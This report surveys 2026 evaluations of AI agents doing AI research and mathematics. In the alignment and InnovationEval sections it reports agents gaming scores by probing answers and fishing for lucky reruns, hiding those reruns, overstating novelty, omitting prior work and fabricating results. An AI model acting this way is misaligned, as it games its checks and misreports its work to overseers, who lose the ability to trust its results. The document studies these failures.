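The models mostly found the same winning ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an approach after one bad run or mistook their own bugs for proof that it didn't work. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful method this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas after changing other parts of the program. Opus 5 beat its previous best result by returning to a setting it had already tuned. Kimi K3 removed two earlier improvements that a later one had made useless. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 looked for pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

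These improvements in research skill came quickly, so a plateau in one model's results may last only until the next model arrives. After 24 hours, Opus 5 had closed more than twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol more than twice as much as GPT-5.5. METR's results show a similar trend. GPT-5 found nothing, while GPT-5.5, which is less than a year newer, found about 1%. In 2025, researchers were still asking whether agents could reproduce known records. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents 19 records to recreate, with optional hints.

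However, Fable 5's 81.7% measures progress toward a record that people had already set, from a starting point well behind it, so it is not an estimate of λ. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning ingredients resembled published work. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this came from the setup or from a real limit of the models. METR's agents started much closer to the best known solution and gained far less. The August runs are good evidence that newer agents can find more of what people already know how to find, but they provide little evidence about whether agents can go beyond it.

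### When agents beat the researchers

Agents compared better with people on a problem from alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described nine agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6, that worked on "weak-to-strong supervision," in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

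Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They kept finding improvements until they had almost reached the best possible score.

Anthropic chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and the gain carried over only partly to other settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, though the coding score was still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a trial of one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system. The method gained half a point, which was within the noise.

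Wen and colleagues suspect their trial was partly to blame, since they tested only one simple way of getting judgments from the larger model. But they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents had worked on. Some agents also cheated, for example by changing individual answers and watching the score to find the correct ones. The researchers disqualified the hacks they detected.

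A follow-up in August suggests that a broader score makes the gains more general. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents using Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each score combined three to five tests, so that the total was zero if even one of them did not improve. For all ten problems, the best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized a single test, the gains did not generalize.

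The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems where the two could be compared, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

The agents' progress varied widely between problems. They closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score on reward hacking after 44 attempts, but only 26% on sycophancy after 221. Nearly all their sycophancy methods used the same basic approach, which was already common in the literature. Agents may therefore stop well short of a perfect score even when they have a clear score to improve and can make hundreds of attempts that each take few resources.

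The follow-up also came closer to production use than the April trial. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the measured safety gap in about 60 hours. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released model, closed 72%. The comparison covers only the ten problems, and the agent had been optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that produced the score.

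### Memory, noise and scale

An agent may look inventive because its training data included the answers. METR first tried starting its agents from a speedrun record set in November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named some that contestants had found after that record. METR left those runs out of its main results. When METR asked the models about records after the 78th, none could name any.

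This does not rule out training on the speedrun itself, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does this. METR says such training could make an agent's early gains look too impressive, or it could use up the easy improvements in advance and make the horizon look too short.

Prime Intellect's models could also still use what they had learned in training, even without internet access. Newer models may have seen more recent papers in training, so some of their lead could come from remembering those papers. Memory probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because models that found the same ideas still got very different results from them.

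Noise is a greater problem for small gains. Two of Prime Intellect's runs with the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, almost as much as GPT-5.5's gain of 56. Fable 5 was 224 steps ahead of GPT-5.5 at that point, a gap much harder to explain by chance. Prime Intellect also accepted a record only if the average of eight training runs beat the target by a set margin. METR re-tested its 1–1.5% gains, which makes them credible too, but it ran each model only once, so its ranking of the models is much less certain.

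The objection about scale is harder to answer. The speedrun's model is tiny compared with commercial ones, and its organizer conceded that some of the contest's methods were unlikely to work at larger sizes. In one encouraging test, described in early contest notes that BlinkDL reproduces in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, applying the October 2024 methods to a model about 12 times larger cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance from $576 to $233. But those methods were mostly human ideas, and agents' adjustments to individual settings may transfer less well, as the maintainer's comments and the failed trial on Sonnet 4 both suggest.

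Agents can avoid the problem of transfer by working directly on the systems a company uses. Google's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs and keeps developing the ones that score best. Cunningham and Shetty report that AlphaEvolve made an important part of the software for training Gemini 23% faster. It also found a better way to schedule computing jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. That is a smaller percentage than Opus 4.8 gained on the speedrun, but it applies to all of Google's compute.

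## How well do AI agents do open-ended research?

AlphaEvolve works on problems for which someone has already written a program and a way to score it. Agents have much less guidance in open-ended research, and so far they have mostly done it badly. In tests published during 2026, the better agents could write the code, run hundreds of experiments and turn the results into a paper, but the research rarely matched good human work. Their main weakness was judgment, as they dropped promising ideas after poor tests and kept working on weak ones.

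### Why it is hard to test

As in the speedrun, a model's apparent discovery may come from its training data. Testers therefore need questions whose answers were published after that data ends, or have not been published at all. These questions soon stop being useful, because the next model may have been trained on the published answers.

Results are also hard to grade without a score. Some developers send AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why acceptance is weak evidence of quality. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and mention only the successes.

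Two tests from 2026 avoid these problems in different ways. Epoch AI gives agents a score to improve but asks them to invent the method. Kirgis and colleagues give agents only a question and have experts grade the answer. In both tests, people choose the question, so the agents don't have to. Researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said this choice largely determines a project's value.

### Inventing a training method

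Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, measures whether an agent can invent a technique as good as one that people recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO is part of post-training, the stage after a model's general training on large amounts of text.

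Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each invent a post-training technique that scored better than a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, equal to running one GPU for about four months, and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, code them, run experiments and analyze the results, repeating this until it succeeded or gave up. Epoch AI then compared each model's improvement with that of SDPO, a technique whose paper neither model had seen.

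On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and a comparison of final scores ignores how much a faster method could have improved in the extra time. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the improvements that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying existing methods that Sol had access to.

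Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain the result. But Fable 5 did better than every other model in Prime Intellect's speedrun tests, so the restriction did not block all research of this kind.

SDPO is also a demanding comparison, because researchers publish the methods that work and don't count the ideas that failed. A person given 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions might well find nothing that works. InnovationEval compares agents with a human success, which is the right standard for judging whether they can replace good researchers, but it doesn't measure how they compare with a typical research project.

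### Misleading write-ups

Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. With enough repeats, a lucky run can make a useless method look good. According to the transcripts, both models realized this but went ahead. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints," meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its write-up entirely.

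The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They gave detailed explanations of mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the agents' reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reader who checked each sentence could still come away believing that the agent had invented something useful.

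OpenAI had already seen such behavior in Sol. Its safety report on GPT-5.6 acknowledges cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results," according to the trade publication R&D World. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had previously evaluated. A company that used these agents for research would have to check all their results.

### Knowing the method was not enough

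Newer models became available before Epoch AI finished its write-up. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorized its details. Testing them could therefore no longer show whether they would have invented the method, only whether an agent that knows a good idea can make it work.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. It then presented another change as its main innovation, though that change added little to its score. Epoch AI also gave the older Fable 5 the full text of the paper. None of these attempts scored as well as the original.

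Besides lacking ideas, the agents gave up on good ones. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that was known to work, much as weaker models had dropped useful changes in the speedrun after one bad result. A researcher with no published paper to rely on constantly has to decide whether to abandon a method, because a failed experiment can mean that either the idea or the code is wrong.

### Two unpublished papers

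Kirgis and colleagues removed the score. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public. They gave an agent a central question from each paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

The first question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits, each controlled by changing the model's internal numbers. The second was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when a change in the data made the model less accurate, but not when the change was harmless.

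The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenClaw, a software framework for running agents. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, a separate budget for chips, and full access to the web. The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Data alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
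| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The engineering went much better. The agents repaired faulty chip setups, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature without human help. Before the test, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions. Eleven predicted whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and nine of them expected this to happen. People had to repair only one fault, a known bug in OpenClaw.

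The graders also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. The trouble came afterward. From the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure:

1. The agents misjudged what good research requires. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data. On the data alarm, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.
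2. They did not answer criticism creatively. Instead of redesigning a weak experiment, they narrowed their claims and added caveats.
3. They did not start over when an approach failed. The agent working on the data alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours and tried no new ones, though it had more than 100 hours left.
4. They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of the money they had for running the model, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.
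5. They lost track of instructions. The agent working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

These failures reinforced one another. The agents began with their most ambitious idea, tested it too weakly, rejected it and moved on to something safer. They repeated this and ended up with the least interesting idea on their list. David Africa, one of the graders, noticed during the run that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

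### What the agents did with criticism

The agents received plenty of accurate criticism. Each could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw nothing else. In fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made. But it listed the serious flaws alongside many small ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. A more lenient outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

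If AI can recognize good research better than it can produce it, companies could use AI reviewers' verdicts to train better agents. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but cannot confirm it. Both papers the AI reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents did not exaggerate. They began with claims that would have attracted attention and withdrew them when the evidence did not support them. In five cases a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five. The choice of model alone does not explain the difference between the two tests, because GPT-5.6 Sol hid its reruns in InnovationEval but honestly reported a negative result when Kirgis and colleagues later gave it the data-alarm question. This may be because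 InnovationEval offered a score that reruns could raise, while the shadow evaluations did not.

### How much the rejections prove

Two papers are a very small sample, and both had to contain the kind of original result expected at a top conference. Agents might do better on questions that need less creativity, or if they could report that they had failed. The task required a paper, which may have led the agent working on the data alarm to present its failure as a finding.

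The graders were not neutral either. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months developing their own answers. Several also co-authored the shadow evaluation study. The study's core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and says this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. Bias could have lowered the scores, but it probably didn't make good papers look bad, because the agents' own AI reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject," a milder verdict than the experts gave.

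Better agent software is the most plausible way to get a different result. Two-thirds of the surveyed collaborators said the software might explain a failure. The OpenClaw bug forced the agent's session to restart 14 times on one question and five times on the other, and each restart erased some of what the agent was keeping track of. Both runs failed in similar ways despite the difference in restarts.

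Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the data-alarm test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. Like the first agent, this one ran experiments too small to settle the question and made no new contribution. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It improved on the first agent in one respect, by finding and using a dataset that had changed in the real world.

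This check makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, but it covers only one question, and the team spent less effort adapting Codex to the task. Attempts to improve the original software had little success. When the team asked Fable 5 to revise it, the model made sweeping changes based on single results, a mistake the revision was meant to prevent. Letting the model reason for longer helped more. Trial runs without extended reasoning produced shallower literature reviews and much worse writing, though they failed in the same basic ways.

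More time alone would probably not have been enough, since the agents did not use all the time they had. However, the human researchers worked for months and used far more chip time, and nobody gave a second group of people the same question, six days and the same budget. The agents fell short of a finished human paper, but we don't know how far they fell short of what people could do under the same limits.

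### A wider range of problems

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents more broadly but in less depth, with 140 tasks across 12 areas of machine learning, from robotics to language models. In each task, the agent must improve one part of a system, such as its training objective, and it sees the full code of at least three strong human methods. The improvement has to work in several settings, and limits on model size stop the agent from winning just by making the model bigger. These are fixed-score problems, but they reward new methods rather than small adjustments to one program.

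On each measure, the weakest human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. No single human method is best on every measure, so the best human methods average 42.6. Agents could test their work up to three times. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 28.1 on its first attempt and 36.0 on its final one, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 34.9. Opus 4.6 beat the human average in two of the 12 areas, robotics and optimization, and Gemini did so in three. On average, the agents did not match the best human methods, whose code they could see, but the gap was modest and varied by area.

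To find the cause, Lyu and colleagues told agents either to invent a method or only to tune the existing one. Weaker models did better when they only had to tune, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same either way. The common claim that AI can tune but not invent therefore fits the weaker models better than the strongest ones.

Extra resources did not close the gap. More attempts raised scores on simpler tasks, but the gains soon leveled off, and on a harder deep-learning task the results stayed below the best human method. Web search and background reading helped only a little. Choosing which experiments to run was a separate problem from having ideas. In another experiment, agents could decide how to divide their compute among small and large trial runs. Only GPT-5.4 did better with this freedom, and it used little of its budget. Opus 4.6 used much of its budget and did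 worse.

Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly combined parts of the methods they had seen and presented the combination as new. Truly new components were rare, and the agents usually gave no reason to expect them to work.

These results are already dated, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are several releases old. Agents could also run only three tests, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

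### Which failures have eased

Agents have improved the most at execution. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts by agents using 2025 models to produce a research paper. Three attempts broke down while the agents were coding or evaluating the experiments. When training ran slowly, the agents treated the delay as an error and replaced the planned design with a simpler one. A conference for AI-written research accepted the paper from the fourth attempt.

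Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, found a similar lack of reliability. They took five published papers, removed the main method from each and asked an agent using GPT-5 to find its own. The agent completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks. It beat the older methods in one of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the paper's method.

By mid-2026, Opus 4.8 could handle all the engineering in the shadow evaluations. Newer models also help people more with this kind of work. In METR's small trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to speed up a training program as much as people using Opus 4.6 did in eight. Execution is still not fully reliable, as the failed attempts to rebuild SDPO show.

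Agents are better at proposing first ideas than at finding different ones when those fail. Their opening hypotheses can already resemble those of experts, and originality received the highest mark in the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about why agents struggle after their first ideas fail. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents get locked into their first view of the problem. The reason affects how quickly the weakness might disappear. If the agents are locked in, a fresh agent that has not seen the failed attempts might get past the obstacle. The agents in the shadow evaluations could start fresh agents but rarely used them this way.

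Agents' judgment has improved the least. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that GPT-5 was impatient, managed its time badly and trusted weak hypotheses too much. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) found impatience and poor use of resources in other models of that generation. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol could do far more engineering, but they still gave up on ideas too early and misused their budgets.

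The newest models also fall short when they have to set their own standards. In a November test by the startup Synthetic Sciences, agents had 12 hours for each of 25 open problems. They could not see how the final evaluation would work, so they had to devise their own ways of measuring progress. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came first with an average score of 0.523. None of the five models reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any problem.

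Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported average scores of 65% for the best two models. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

There are signs that AI research skills are improving overall. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report fast gains that are becoming harder to measure. Owen and Bye think the models they tested did far better than models from a year earlier would have. But no one has yet repeated the shadow evaluations with the latest models, which would be the most direct test of whether research judgment is improving.

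How much this weakness slows AI research depends on how much of the work requires such judgment. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is improving well-defined scores. If most of it is improving scores, agents could keep speeding up progress for a long time despite their poor judgment. If the important advances need open-ended research, human researchers will limit the pace until agents learn to do it.

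## Do AI's mathematical discoveries count against the argument?

In early 2026, mathematics looked like a clear case of AI using up the easy problems. The 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, and people later tried AI on them. Cunningham and Shetty quote Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, who counted "fifty-odd" that AI had helped solve and "like six hundred to go."

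Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that mathematicians had forgotten many of the solved problems until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were simple changes to well-known techniques. In January, Tao estimated that AI could solve only 1–2% of open problems with minimal human help, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*.

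Tao compared the AI tools to machines that can jump two meters, higher than any person, and have just been released into a mountain range. They had already reached the tops of the lowest walls, and he thought they might get over "a few more" after the next big advance in the models. He also found the tools bad at partial progress, because an attempt either solved the problem or left nothing to build on.

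### From obscure problems to famous ones

The models did improve, and they solved far more than a few problems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points can lie exactly one unit apart, a famous problem that many papers had studied. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On October 6, it released results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The 372 include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important.

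Several more results came within five days in November. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Three days later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. The method uses no randomness, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a combination that researchers had sought for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas.

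On November 24, OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). One solution is a method for linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of limits) whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. The other is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid.

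### Two problems that many people had tried

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into the frequencies it contains. Phones, medical scanners and video software all use it. For a signal of *n* values, the obvious method takes about *n*² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about *n* log *n* steps. A signal of a million values needs about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

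Engineers had strong reasons to look for a faster method, but for six decades nobody found a general one whose step count grew more slowly. OpenAI's October release contained one that was very slightly faster, as Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Seven weeks later the company established how fast the best possible method is under the standard way of counting steps, according to Andreas Maier (2026) in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*. That method takes about *n* times the square root of log *n* steps, or about 4.5 million for a million values. These counts ignore constant factors, so an engineer can't use them to work out how much time the new method would save.

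The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and near a large number *x* about one in ln *x* is prime. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis by imagining that each number *x* had an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the actual count of primes up to *n* is about as close to the expected count as it would be in this random process, with an error not much larger than √*n*. Up to a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the standard estimate misses by only about 38,000. But the hypothesis covers every *n*, so counting primes cannot prove it.

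In March, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Mathematicians do not yet know which of these the proof contains, because it is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

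### A longer reach

These results refute the claim that AI cannot do original research. Some of the proofs may turn out to rearrange known techniques, as Adamczewski and Bloom warn, but many human solutions do too.

These discoveries also refute any version of the argument which assumes that the range of problems AI agents can solve stays fixed. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting Erdős conjectures still open in August and gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

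The apple-picking model is consistent with this, because each stronger AI model sets off a new burst of discoveries. Forecasters misjudged the size of the burst. According to Williams, Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Anyone who argues that the next problems in AI research will be too hard for the next model has to make the same kind of forecast.

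People still did part of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Almost all the October results came from a simple prompt, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes Alpöge guiding Claude through repeated attempts that moved closer to a proof. With an expert's guidance, AI could make the partial progress that Tao had found missing. People may also have been able to prove the hypothesis on their own. Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof without AI, which mathematicians are still checking.

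Mathematicians had also stated most of these questions long ago. Proving a known conjecture is closer to a fixed-score problem than to open-ended research, because the conjecture defines what counts as success. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that the statements of crucial intermediate results are often much harder to discover than to prove.

### How often the attempts failed

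Tao warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI's successes came among many unreported failures. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, it said each had cost under $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. For October, OpenAI did publish how many problems its model had tried. The table adds three earlier or more controlled cases, including an agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran on formal statements of Erdős problems.

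| AI system | Tried | Solved | Unsolved for each one solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 problems | 23 (small improvements) | 2 |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent | 353 statements | 9 | 38 |
| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | about 4,000 problems | 372 (some only in part) | 10 |
| The same, full solutions only | about 4,000 problems | about 234 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 conjectures | 2 | 33 |
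| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 conjectures | 5 | 13 |

The problems differ too much in difficulty for these ratios to rank the systems. But the ratios show that AI failed on most of the problems it tried, even during its most productive months in mathematics.

The repeated attempts by GPT-6 Astra also show the limits of what it could solve. It resolved five conjectures, including one from Erdős's "first serious problem," from 1931, about how large the numbers in a set must be if no two different selections have the same total. Astra disproved his conjecture in two of four attempts. It proved two others in only one of three attempts each, so trying again sometimes helped. But it made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without solving any of them.

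Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the first two solutions at about $10,000 each, including failed attempts. Reaching five solutions cost more than $220,000 in total, or more than $44,000 each. This looks like diminishing returns within one model, although some of the extra spending went to solving the same conjectures again.

### Why these failures did little harm

In October, about nine in ten of the problems yielded no result, yet the day of the release still counts among the most productive in the history of mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed problem took as much computing, the cost per result was about $1,100 to $11,000, including failures.

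Failures do so little harm because software can tell a valid proof from an invalid one. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled Alpöge's proof within about a day and that several independent checkers accepted it. Mathematicians could therefore accept the result before anyone fully understood it. As of November 20, Aaronson knew of no AI result with a Lean proof that had needed to be retracted, though several without one had been. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

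Even in mathematics, someone has to make sure the software is checking the right statement. For one Erdős problem, Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent disproved the conjecture under one definition of "density" and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. This difficulty did not arise with the Riemann hypothesis because experts had vetted its formal statement before the proof existed.

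An idea for training AI has no comparable checker. Testing the idea may be slow and expensive, and noise can make a useless change look good, as happened in METR's speedrun test.

### Will AI research follow mathematics?

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI's rapid progress in math will be repeated in AI development. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and in 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem, in 88 hours. Patel accepts Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields, but AI solved Navier–Stokes without that ability.

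Patel thinks the ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof mainly for the understanding it brings, while AI companies mostly want methods that work, even without a theory to explain them. Laboriously working through conjectures would therefore be worth much more in machine learning than in mathematics.

Many advances in AI also combine existing ideas, which suits a persistent agent with broad knowledge. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers had identified its main ingredient, attention, before the design appeared in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

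Patel concludes from all this that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Erdil is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

The transformer example is weaker than it looks, because in hindsight we overlook the combinations that failed. A researcher in 2015 would have had to train models to find out which of many plausible combinations worked.

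Cindy Wu raises a more basic objection, which Patel discusses in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Before an agent can improve a score, someone has to define it. Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot game.

Patel replies that the main stage of training already has a good measure, the model's error in predicting text it has not seen. A real advance also tends to show up on many measures. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it turned out to be good at generating images too. Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han also found that better data explained more of the progress since 2019 than better network designs. The main gains came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. Testing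 this one claim about data took perhaps as much as $100,000 of chip time, at least a hundred times the estimated cost of a typical October result.

Patel is right that such measures exist, but having one has not been enough for rapid progress. METR's speedrun agents had this kind of measure and still gained very little. Cunningham and Shetty also expect this stage of training to be relatively hard for agents, because learning whether a change will work at scale is expensive.

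Those tests used models from before the autumn's discoveries. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the 68 Erdős conjectures, so its weak result in InnovationEval may not show how well newer models can do AI research. But the newest models are also uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm in November, but that same month it fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

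## When does a high failure rate slow research down?

OpenAI's model could fail on nine in ten mathematics problems and still be highly productive because each attempt took few resources and mathematicians had good ways to check proofs. Failure slows research when each true success takes too many resources, counting those spent on the failed trials, on the successful one, and on telling them apart.

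### The cost of one true success

Suppose agents propose 1,000 ideas for training a model better, and 20 of them would help. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A company tests each idea in one training run. Of the 20 good ideas, 16 (80%) pass the test. Of the 980 bad ideas, 49 (5%) pass by luck. About three-quarters of the 65 ideas that pass are therefore false positives.

To find the real improvements, the company makes eight more runs for each of the 65 ideas that passed. We assume for simplicity that these extra runs always give the right answer. They bring the total to 1,520 runs for 16 improvements, or 95 runs per improvement.

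Each improvement costs $95,000 if a run costs $1,000, and $95 million if a run costs $1 million, even though 98.4% of the ideas fail in both cases. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on training, a change that makes training 1% cheaper saves $10 million a year. Searching for such a change is therefore a bargain at $1,000 a run but loses money at $1 million a run.

Harder problems take more runs per improvement. If only 10 of the 1,000 ideas are good, each improvement takes about 183 runs instead of 95. A pass on the first test also becomes less reliable, because six out of seven ideas that pass are false positives.

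Companies keep the cost down by trying ideas on small models first. If the first 1,000 runs cost $1,000 each and every idea that passes gets one $1 million run on a large model, each improvement costs about $4.1 million. Most of that money goes to large runs for the 49 false positives. If the company first spends $520,000 on the eight repeat runs of each passing idea on the small model, it avoids those 49 large runs, and the cost per improvement falls to about $1.1 million. This only works if results on the small model predict results on the large one well.

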